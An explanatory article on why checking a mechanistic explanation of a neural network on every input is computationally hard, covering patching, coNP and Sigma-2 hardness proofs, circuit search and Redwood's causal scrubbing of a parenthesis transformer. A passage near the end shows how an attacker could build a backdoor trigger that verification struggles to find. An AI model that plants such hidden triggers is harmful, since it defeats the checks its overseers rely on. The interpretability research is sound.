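# The cost of checking a mechanistic explanation of a neural network on every input

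## Finding an explanation and checking one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, often billions, that a training procedure sets automatically. Developers write the training procedure, but they do not write, and mostly do not know, the method the trained network uses to label an image or complete a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method by studying the network's internals. It produces mechanistic explanations, which are claims about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what those parts compute.

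Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. They criticize researchers in the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. That habit is risky where safety is at stake. Tests of a network's outputs cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas an explanation known to hold on every input would cover the rest as well. So it matters whether anyone can confirm that an explanation holds on every input, and how much work that takes.

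### Components, activations and circuits

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, which consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input.

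Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks of ordinary neurons then process each position separately. A researcher can take the neuron, the head or the whole layer as the unit of study. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) leave that choice to the user and treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

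A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim is enough to produce a behaviour. The whole network is trivially a circuit for anything it does, so researchers look for small ones.

### Patching and faithfulness

A circuit cannot run by itself because its components take inputs from components outside it, so the missing activations need substitutes. Patching means replacing an internal activation with another value, which can be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation on another input. When that other input is chosen at random, the method is called resampling ablation. Zero is the crudest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that wiping out activations tends to push a network further from its normal operating conditions than swapping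 in real ones.

*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to activation patching for non-experts, gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that deal with the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replaces one component's activation with the saved Louvre value, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". A large shift is evidence that the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the experiment cannot pick out components that handle the language or the type of question. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out the language components instead. Each comparison takes three runs of the network, one for each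 prompt and one with the patch in place.

Patching one component at a time can mislead. Suppose a late component switches on if either of two earlier ones, A or B, is on. Damaging only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still switches the late component on, so a researcher who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the late component needs both A and B, a similar problem arises when the researcher starts from a damaged run and restores one component at a time, because restoring either alone has no effect. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching everything outside it at once, on a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives.

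Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit agrees with the full network, by a stated measure on stated inputs. The measure might be exact equality of outputs, or a numerical gap no larger than some tolerance. For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores the model assigns to the right answer and to a wrong one. Researchers usually average such a measure over a dataset, but a good average can hide large errors. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which a circuit approximated the network well on average over a task but badly on individual inputs.

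The stated inputs matter as much as the measure. A patching result covers only inputs drawn from the distribution the researcher used. Heimersheim and Nanda list this among the technique's basic limits.

### Three tasks

M(x) is the network's output on input x, and C(x) is the circuit's output on x, with everything outside the circuit patched according to a fixed rule.

Proposing an explanation means searching through subsets of the network's components. A network with 300 components has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, which is too many to try them all. A standard shortcut, which Hadad and colleagues describe, starts from the full network and goes through the components in order, deleting each one whose removal leaves the remainder faithful. One sweep needs one faithfulness test per component. If the researcher repeats the sweep until no single component can be deleted, the number of tests can grow with the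 square of the number of components.

Checking an explanation on given inputs means confirming that

C(x) = M(x) for each x in a list.

Checking an explanation on a list of k inputs takes only k runs of the network and k runs of the circuit. When the list is a random draw from a stated distribution, the procedure is a sample check.

Checking it on all inputs means confirming that

C(x) = M(x) for all x in the domain,

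where the domain is the full set of inputs that the explanation is about. This is a whole-domain check, and its verdict has to cover inputs that nobody has run. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, draw the same line between "local" circuits, faithful on a finite set of known inputs, and "global" ones, faithful on every possible input.

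Hadad and colleagues have a toy network small enough to do all this by hand. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂. Components v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, components v₄ and v₅ both output 1 exactly when the two bits differ, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network's output is 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. The duplicates cancel, so the network as a whole just returns x₂. Here are three candidate circuits, with the components outside each one set to zero:

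| x₁, x₂ | Full network | Circuit {v₁} | Circuit {v₂, v₄} | Circuit {v₁, v₂} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher's test inputs all had x₁ = 0, the circuit {v₁, v₂} would pass, even though it is wrong on half the domain. The other two circuits match the network on every input, yet they share no components. So a perfect score on every input shows that a circuit's components are enough to reproduce the output under this patching rule, but not that they are the only set that can.

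### How large the domain is

A network with only four possible inputs is unusually easy to check. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, treat a classifier as a function of n Boolean features, each 0 or 1. Such a function has 2ⁿ possible inputs. For n = 20 that is about a million, which a computer can work through quickly if the network is small. For n = 100 it is about 10³⁰, and checking them all at a billion inputs a second would take about 40 trillion years. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 Boolean features, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images.

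The same problem arises with language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts exactly 20 tokens long. A test set of a billion prompts covers about one in 10⁸⁵ of them. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so it would be reasonable to restrict the domain to sensible text. But that requires a precise definition of which prompts are sensible, and an attacker could still enter prompts that fall outside it.

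If the inputs are real numbers, such as pixel brightness on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many, so checking them one at a time would never finish. A check that covers every input must therefore handle whole regions of inputs at once.

### Why one failure outweighs many passes

A counterexample is an input on which the explanation and the network disagree. A single counterexample refutes the claim that C(x) = M(x) for all x, no matter how many other inputs passed. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network and the circuit once each on that input.

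Passing many tests does not prove that an explanation holds on every input. Suppose a network behaves exactly as its explanation describes except when the prompt is one particular string of 20 tokens, which the explanation does not mention. A billion tests that miss the string would give the same results as they would for a network without the exception. Ruling out such an exception requires either testing every input or finding an argument that covers the untested ones. A random sample can support a statistical limit on how often the explanation fails under the distribution that supplied the sample.

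How easily an explanation can be refuted also depends on how strong its claim is. Many published circuits are not claimed to match the network's output on every input, only to meet a weaker standard, such as recovering 90% of the network's performance on a task. One bad input does not refute a claim about an average, so the weaker claim is easier to defend, but it is also less useful to someone worried about that input.

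### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A method counts as fast if, on an input of size n, its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that have a fast method. Three larger classes matter for checking explanations, and Sudoku on grids of any size gives an example of each.

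NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. Finding a solution may take a long time, but it is easy to check a filled-in grid against the rules, and a correct grid proves that a solution exists. *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) uses Sudoku and jigsaws as examples.

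In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is the question of whether a puzzle's known solution is its only one. A second solution proves that the answer is no, but if the answer is yes, there may be no comparably short proof. A whole-domain check of a circuit on Boolean inputs has the same form, since a single counterexample proves that the circuit fails the check.

Sigma-2 contains questions of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, a quickly checked condition holds?" For example, the setter of a puzzle might start from a completed grid and ask whether some choice of 20 numbers to leave printed would make that grid the only solution. This question has two layers of difficulty, a search over choices of printed numbers and, for each choice, a check against every way of filling in the blanks. Finding a small circuit that agrees with the network on every input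 has the same two layers.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class, so the complete problems are the most difficult members. For example, Sudoku on grids of any size is complete for NP, so a fast general Sudoku solver would also yield fast methods for many scheduling and routing problems. Membership in a class puts only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. A hardness proof is needed to show that checking or finding circuits is as difficult as its class allows, and Adolfi and colleagues give several.

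Hardness here refers to the worst case. If the conjectures below hold, no method is both always correct and fast on every network, though some networks may still be easy to check. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is appropriate because so little is known about which networks are typical. They grant that trained networks might have some structure that general methods could exploit, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

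It also rests on conjectures, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they were equal, coNP and Sigma-2 would collapse into P as well, and every Boolean question above would have a fast method. Barceló and colleagues say it is strongly believed that P, NP and Sigma-2 are different classes, each larger than the one before. Two related conjectures were reported settled in late 2026. In October, Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, reported on his blog that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for n variables. That is less than exponential but still far more than any fixed power of n, so 3SAT remains hard in the sense defined here, though "hard" can no longer be taken to mean "takes about 2ⁿ steps". An Anthropic model has also produced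 a proof of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and the proof checker Lean has verified it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. That proof leaves P versus NP open.

### Three questions for any check

To compare reports that a circuit "passed" or an explanation "held up", a reader needs to know which inputs the result covers, how much computation the check took, and what a pass rules out. For the circuit {v₁} in the toy network, the result covers all four inputs, and the check took eight runs, four of the network and four of the circuit. A pass rules out any difference in output between the circuit and the network, but it does not rule out the rival circuit {v₂, v₄}.

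## Why checking a circuit on every input is computationally hard

Checking the circuit {v₁} on every input took only eight runs because the toy network had just two input bits. For larger networks, a fast method would have to check the circuit without trying every input. A method that was always correct and always fast could also be used to solve a large family of logic problems for which no fast method is known. The proof turns a logic problem into a neural network.

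### Logic gates made from ReLU neurons

Barceló and colleagues show how to build the three basic logic gates from ReLU neurons. When every input is 0 or 1, a single neuron is enough for NOT and for AND:

NOT x = relu(1 − x)

x₁ AND … AND xₙ = relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

With three inputs, for example, the AND neuron subtracts 2 from their sum. The result is 1 if all three inputs are on. Otherwise it is zero or negative, and ReLU outputs 0.

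A single ReLU neuron cannot compute OR, even for two inputs. Suppose its weights are a and b and its constant is c. The output has to be 1 when only x₁ is on, when only x₂ is on, and when both are on, so a + c, b + c and a + b + c must all equal 1. That forces a and b to be 0 and c to be 1, and then the neuron outputs 1 even when both inputs are off. Two neurons in a row do the job, in a form given by *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026):

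x₁ OR … OR xₙ = relu(1 − relu(1 − (x₁ + … + xₙ)))

The inner neuron outputs 1 only if every input is off, and the outer neuron reverses that.

In a multilayer perceptron, each neuron takes input only from the layer just before it. If a logic gate needs a value from an earlier layer, a chain of neurons that each compute relu(x) can carry the value forward, since relu(x) = x when x is 0 or 1. A final step function rounds the output to 0 or 1. Barceló and colleagues can use these pieces to quickly convert any logical formula into a network that computes it.

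### A network that contains a formula

Take any logical formula F with variables x₁ to xₙ, and build a network with one extra input bit, y:

M(x, y) = y OR F(x)

A researcher might propose the explanation "the network copies y". The matching circuit keeps the neurons that carry y to the output and zeroes the neurons that compute F, so C(x, y) = y.

If y is 1, the network and the circuit both output 1. If y is 0, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs F(x). They therefore disagree exactly when y is 0 and F(x) is 1, so the explanation is right on every input exactly when no assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes F true.

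The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment makes a formula true, and it is NP-complete. Deciding whether no assignment does is the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped, so it is coNP-complete. A fast whole-domain checker for circuits would let us solve this second problem quickly for any formula F. We could convert F into a network and check the explanation "copies y", which holds on every input exactly when no assignment makes F true. The whole-domain check is therefore coNP-hard. It is also in coNP, since a counterexample is a short proof that the answer is no, so it is coNP-complete.

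This kind of argument is standard in complexity theory. Barceló and colleagues prove a closely related result, that checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the network's output whatever the other features are. In the network above, checking whether y = 0 is enough to fix the output at 0 again means checking whether F has no satisfying assignment.

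Even a researcher who can read every weight and reconstruct F completely has no fast general way to tell whether F is ever true.

### The same network with two variables

A small formula, F, illustrates what the check has to detect. F is true only when all four clauses below are true. Each clause has one neuron, which outputs 1 when the clause is false.

| Clause | Neuron | The one assignment (x₁, x₂) that makes the clause false |
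| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ or x₂ | relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0, 0 |
| x₁ or not x₂ | relu(x₂ − x₁) | 0, 1 |
| not x₁ or x₂ | relu(x₁ − x₂) | 1, 0 |
| not x₁ or not x₂ | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1, 1 |

One more neuron computes F as relu(1 − t), where t is the sum of the four outputs. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so t is always 1 and F is always 0. The explanation "copies y" is therefore right on all eight inputs.

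If we now delete the clause "not x₁ or not x₂" and its neuron, the remaining clauses are all true when x₁ = x₂ = 1, so t is 0 and F is 1. If y is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0. The two agree on the other seven inputs, as they did before the deletion.

Whether the circuit is correct also depends on which inputs are allowed. Suppose all four clauses are in place, but the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, every clause neuron outputs 0, so F is 1. A circuit that was right on every Boolean input is now wrong at that point whenever y is 0.

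Finding the one failure among eight inputs is easy, but it quickly gets harder as the number of variables grows. Suppose F has 40 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. Counting y, there are 2⁴¹ inputs, about 2.2 trillion, and the circuit fails on one of them. A million random tests would have about a 5 in 10 million chance of finding that input, and an even chance would require about 1.5 trillion tests. At a billion inputs a second, a computer could still check all 2.2 trillion in under 40 minutes, but checking every input would be infeasible with 100 variables.

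### Other versions of the check

Comparing two networks on every input is hard even when their outputs need not match exactly and the inputs are not restricted to 0 and 1. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving the outputs of two ReLU networks always differ by less than a chosen tolerance is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses a looser standard, since a user of a classifier may care only about the top label, and proves that finding an input on which two networks' top labels differ is NP-complete.

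A counterexample with real-valued inputs might need too many digits to serve as a short proof. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by listing which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Once those states are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard fast method, can determine whether any input produces both those states and the forbidden output. The list is short even if the input needs many digits. Checking each combination of states this way could also cover infinitely many inputs, but a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

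*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that there is a fast test for whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer each compute the same function on all real inputs. The question is coNP-complete at any fixed depth of two or more hidden layers.

A global necessary reason is a condition that every input must meet for a network to give it a particular label. For example, if a network rejects only applications that lack a signature, then lacking a signature is a global necessary reason for rejection. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) proves that checking such a condition for a multilayer perceptron is coNP-complete, and the proof uses the same conversion from formulas to networks.

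### Finding a small circuit for one input

So far we have assumed that the researcher already has a circuit and only needs to check it. Adolfi and colleagues mostly study the problem of finding one. Since the whole network is always a faithful circuit, finding one is hard only when it has to be small. Their basic problem is therefore to decide, given a network M, an input x and a size limit k, whether some circuit with at most k neurons gives the same output as M on x.

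For a single input, checking a proposed circuit takes only two runs, but finding one is NP-complete. The proof starts from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a group of people contains k who all know one another, and turns the group into a four-layer network. A single input neuron feeds one neuron for each person. Each pair of people who know each other also has a neuron, which switches on if both of their neurons are on. The output neuron switches on if the number of active pair neurons is at least k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a group of k.

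Suppose A, B and C all know one another and D knows only C. The network has ten neurons: the input, four people, four pairs and the output. With k = 3, the output needs three active pairs. A circuit with eight neurons can provide them by keeping the input, the output, A, B, C and the three pairs among them. Any other choice of three pairs includes C–D and involves all four people, which brings the total to nine neurons. In general, a circuit with k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exists exactly when there is a clique of size k, meaning k people who all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques.

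The clique network has only one input neuron, so its whole domain is two inputs, 0 and 1. On input 0, every neuron stays off, and both the network and the circuit output 0. Checking the circuit on the whole domain therefore takes only two runs of the network and two of the circuit. Finding the small circuit is still as hard as before, because there are too many subsets of neurons to try. The network y OR F(x) has the opposite problem. The circuit "copies y" is easy to propose but hard to check, because there are too many inputs.

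The clique network always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, however large the group. Keeping a network shallow or its weights simple therefore does not make small circuits easy to find.

### Finding a small circuit for every input

A large network usually has both problems at once. The question is then whether some circuit with at most k neurons matches the network everywhere:

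there is a C with at most k neurons such that, for every x, C(x) = M(x)

The part after "such that" is the check on every input. For a single input, the words "for every x" drop out, and the circuit itself is a short proof that the answer is yes. For all inputs, checking a given circuit is still coNP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the all-inputs version of the problem is Sigma-2-complete.

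Their proof starts from formulas made of terms joined by OR, where each term joins up to three variables or their negations by AND. Such a formula is a tautology if it is true under every assignment. The known Sigma-2-hard problem is to decide, given a tautology, whether some k of its terms are enough to keep it one. For example, take these five terms:

- x₁ and x₂
- x₁ and not x₂
- not x₁ and x₂
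- not x₁ and not x₂
- x₁

The first four terms cover one assignment each and together form a tautology. The term "x₁" covers two assignments, so it can replace the first two terms, and three terms are enough to form a tautology.

The network for such a formula has neurons for each variable and its negation, a pair of neurons for each term, and an output neuron that switches on if any term is true. An extra neuron blocks every term unless, for each variable, it receives a signal from the variable or its negation. Deleting any variable neuron makes the extra neuron fail on some input, so a faithful circuit has to keep them all. Only the pairs for terms can be removed. Finding a small enough circuit therefore means finding a small enough set of terms, and checking a circuit means checking that at least one of the terms it keeps is still true under every assignment.

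Since the formula is a tautology, the full network outputs 1 on every input. Even though this behaviour is simple and known in advance, finding the smallest part of the network that produces it is Sigma-2-hard.

Adolfi and colleagues point out that a researcher can translate the one-input search into SAT and use SAT solvers, programs that often handle large NP-complete problems well even though those problems are hard in the worst case. If the standard conjectures hold, there is no fast translation into SAT for the all-inputs search. They also think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some published circuits look faithful on a dataset and then fail on other inputs. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation would also fit: the search methods used only the dataset, so nothing pushed them towards circuits that work on other inputs.

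### Removing neurons instead of changing inputs

A check can be hard even when it covers only one input. A circuit robustness check determines whether the network's output on a given input stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons are removed from a chosen region. This matters to researchers because networks often contain backups, as in the earlier example of a component that switches on if either A or B is on. A component may therefore help produce a behaviour even if the behaviour continues after that component is removed.

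Adolfi and colleagues prove that this question is coNP-complete even for a single input. The claim must now hold for every set of neurons rather than every input. With 1,000 neurons in the region and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion sets of five to rule out, and a single set whose removal changes the output refutes the claim. The check is practical for small regions. A region of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a researcher can try each one on the input.

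### Settling for less than the smallest circuit

Even a circuit that is only close to the minimum size can be hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues show that, unless P equals NP, no family of fast methods can get within every chosen percentage of the minimum, whether the circuit has to be right on one input or on all of them. Their result doesn't rule out a fast method with a larger fixed margin, such as one that never returns a circuit more than ten times the minimum size. Under a further conjecture, they do rule out every fixed margin for a related problem, choosing the smallest set of activations to patch in order to change an output.

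They also argue, under further conjectures, that no fast method can be right on all but a small number of cases, or right with high probability on every case, but they only sketch the proof.

The more useful compromise is to give up on size altogether and ask for a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one known neuron, the breaking point, whose removal makes the output wrong. For a single input, a binary search finds one quickly:

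1. Put the neurons in any order in which to remove them. With nothing removed the output is right, and with everything removed it is assumed to be wrong.
2. Remove the first half of the list and run what is left.
3. If the output is still right, the search continues among larger removals. If it is wrong, the search continues among smaller ones.
4. Keep halving the range until one removal size gives the right output and the next gives the wrong one. The neuron that makes the difference is the breaking point.

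For a network of 1,000 neurons, this search takes about ten runs. It works even if removing more neurons sometimes corrects the output, because it only has to find one place in the list where the output goes from right to wrong. There must be such a place, since the output is right at the start of the list and wrong at the end.

The circuit the search finds can depend heavily on the order in which it removes components. In the six-component toy network of Hadad and colleagues, the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 produces the output 1. For this input, the search finds the circuit {v₁} if it removes components from v₆ down to v₁, but the whole network if it goes from v₁ up to v₆. The breaking point is v₁ in both cases, and both results meet the definition of a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit can therefore be full of neurons that do nothing useful, and the researcher can be sure only that the breaking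 point matters.

Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery, a popular method by Conmy and colleagues that deletes components one at a time. The method runs fast, so it is unlikely to be solving the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits it finds contain surplus components and vary so much with the settings.

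The binary search is fast because each step takes little computation. If the circuit had to be right on every input, each step would include a check of the whole domain, which is a coNP-complete problem. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the search would need about ten of these checks. Adolfi and colleagues list the difficulty of finding quasi-minimal circuits for all inputs as an open problem.

### Constructed networks and trained ones

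The networks people use might be easier than the worst case, since nobody trains networks to contain cliques or tautologies. Barceló and colleagues raise this point about their own work, and would like an analysis that depends less on the worst case and more on which features of a model make it difficult to interpret in practice.

Training a network is also computationally hard in the worst case, yet developers train networks with billions of weights every day. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest, who proved that deciding whether any weights make a network with only two hidden neurons and one output fit a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a stronger result, which applies even when the learner may output any efficient predictor. It notes that this hardness holds if one assumes nothing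 about the data, and that real data may be easier to learn from.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because the theorem is about fitting every example perfectly, and training can succeed without doing that. A developer is usually happy with weights that fit most examples, and can measure how good they are on a test set. But someone who wants to know that an explanation has no exceptions can't settle for showing that it holds on most inputs, which is a weaker claim.

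Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis mainly on the grounds that little is known about typical networks. They also cite experiments in which circuits turned out to be unfaithful and discovery methods disagreed with one another. These experiments show that current methods fail on trained networks, but they are fairly weak evidence because a bad method can fail even on an easy problem.

They also discuss redundancy, a kind of structure that might help. If a network does the same thing in many ways, it contains many small circuits, and a search is more likely to find one. But then the researcher has several competing explanations and no obvious reason to prefer the one the search happened to find. In the toy network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} already pose this problem.

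Trained networks probably have regularities that make circuits easier to find than in the worst case. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to find circuits by removing connections from a model, with a reward for staying faithful. A single trained agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours it was trained on and for others it had not seen, without a new search for each. Its skill should not carry over to new behaviours if each one were an unrelated worst-case problem. The experiment does not show whether the circuits are the smallest possible, or whether they hold for inputs outside the tests.

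The most relevant recent result for checking comes from *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which works out which sets of weights give the same function in three-layer networks with a bottleneck (a narrow layer). This yields a fast test of whether two such networks agree on all real inputs, as long as their weights are generic, which roughly means free of exact coincidences such as weights that cancel perfectly. Without these assumptions, the problem is coNP-hard. Trained weights rarely contain exact coincidences, so the test looks promising for trained networks.

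The test is less helpful for checking circuits, because a circuit sets many components to zero, and the test excludes exactly that sort of coincidence. Generic weights would not make the check easy on Boolean inputs either. Adding a tiny random amount to every weight in the network y OR F(x) would remove the coincidences, but the final step function would still round each output to the same 0 or 1, so the check would be as hard as before.

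Software verifiers can answer some questions about a small trained network's behavior on its whole input domain. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so the verifiers' success is good evidence that some trained networks, at least small ones, are easier to check than the worst case. Nobody has yet described the structure of large trained networks well enough to say whether the same is true of them.

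Easy typical cases are less reassuring when someone may have tampered with the network. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce an exception that is especially hard to find, but someone who can edit the weights or the training data may want one. The network y OR F(x) is a simple model of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's output. F is true only on the trigger, so the network behaves normally on every other input. An attacker could choose an F on which all known solvers are slow, and experience with ordinary networks would then be a poor guide to this one.

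## Causal scrubbing of a parenthesis checker

Researchers mostly run sample checks, since nobody expects a fast method for checking every explanation on every input. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a general recipe for such checks. The researcher writes the explanation as a hypothesis precise enough to determine which activations inside the network should be interchangeable. An algorithm then makes as many of these swaps as it can, choosing them at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

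### A transformer that reads parentheses

The team's first example was a small transformer that labels strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each. A head's name gives its layer and its place in the layer, both counted from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer. The network labels 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

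One way to check whether a string is balanced is to read it from right to left, adding 1 to a running total at each ")" and subtracting 1 at each "(". The string is balanced if the total never drops below zero and ends at zero. The string "(())" passes both tests. The string "())(" has equal numbers of the two symbols, but its total drops to −1 at the first step. The string "()))" never drops below zero, but it ends at 2.

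Earlier work had led the team to think the network does something similar. In their explanation, heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate whether the two symbols occur equally often, and head 2.1 indicates whether the running total ever drops below zero.

### Writing the explanation as a hypothesis

A hypothesis consists of a graph G of the network, an interpretation graph I, and a correspondence c between the two.

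Each node of G is a computation inside the network. Researchers can redraw the network in any form that gives the same output on every input in the dataset, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms or merging several steps into one. The team's basic graph of the parenthesis network had five computations. Three were the contributions of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and a fourth combined all the terms the team considered unimportant.

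The nodes of I compute things a person can understand, such as whether there are equal numbers of ( and ). The correspondence c pairs each node of I with a different node of G, and if an edge connects two nodes in I, an edge must connect their partners in G. The researcher takes any node of G without a partner to be unimportant.

If two inputs give the same value at a node of I, their activations at the partner node in G should be interchangeable. Checking this is weaker than checking what a "yes" looks like as an activation, which the correspondence doesn't specify.

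### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D computes whether at least one of the two tests is true. Node C and the third number are hypothesized to be unimportant.

Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both 5 and 8 are greater than 3, so the hypothesis permits replacing A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. It permits the same swap at D, since each input has at least one number greater than 3. It does not permit the swap at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

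The algorithm combines many such swaps in a single run:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and start at the output node of G.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the current node. For each one with a partner in I, draw a random input that gives the same value as the reference at that partner.
3. Move to that node, make the newly drawn input its reference, and repeat step 2 for the nodes that feed it. Continue until you reach the network's input.
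4. For feeding nodes without a partner, draw one unrestricted random input and use their activations on it.
5. Compute the activations from the input back up to the output, and score the output against the label of the original reference input.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7) and the algorithm draws (8, 0, 4) for node D. The inputs for A and B then have to match (8, 0, 4), not the original reference. A might get (4, 1, 2), because 4, like 8, is greater than 3, and B might get (7, 3, 9), because 3, like 0, is not. D then combines a "yes" from A with a "no" from B. The reference would have given two yeses, but if the hypothesis is right, the output should be the same.

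The swaps on the parenthesis network can be just as drastic. If the reference is the balanced string "(())", heads 1.0 and 2.0 can run on "())(" and "(()))(", each of which has as many opening as closing parentheses. Head 2.1 can run on "()))", and the unimportant terms can come from "((((". None of these four strings is balanced, yet under the hypothesis the network should still output "balanced".

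The average score over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation. It should be close to the network's ordinary average score if the hypothesis is right.

### Why the replacements are real activations

Resampling ablation replaces an unimportant component's activation with its activation on another input. Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but it would test whether the network works equally well without the component. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean only that it carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling tests this claim because the component keeps its usual range of activations and loses only their connection to the current input.

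The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example in which zeroing a module is misleading. A network normally uses modules M1 and M2. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off, so it has learned to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 is off. If a researcher sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks irrelevant. If the researcher instead gives M2 its activation from another input, M3 does not compensate, so the network uses the wrong information and performance drops.

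Replacing an activation with its average also has problems, because the average may be unlike any single activation and the network's response to it can be arbitrary. Suppose a network that predicts a number gives larger answers when an unimportant module's activation is replaced with its average. The module will then look useful on data where the network's answers are usually too high, and harmful on data where they are usually too low.

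### Scores on the parenthesis network

The team scored the network by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. Confident mistakes cost the most. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003. As a baseline, the team shuffled the labels so that they had no connection to the network's outputs, which raised the loss to 4.30. Loss recovered measures where the scrubbed network falls between these two:

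loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

A hypothesis that permits no harmful swaps scores 100%, and one that treats the output as unrelated to the input scores 0%. Scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns against reading the score as a true fraction and presents it as an aid for comparing hypotheses.

The team ran each hypothesis on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, drawing the strings from a pool of 100,000.

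| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal counts, head 2.1 checks the running total | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As in the second row, plus where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the second row, plus how head 2.1 checks each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
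| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

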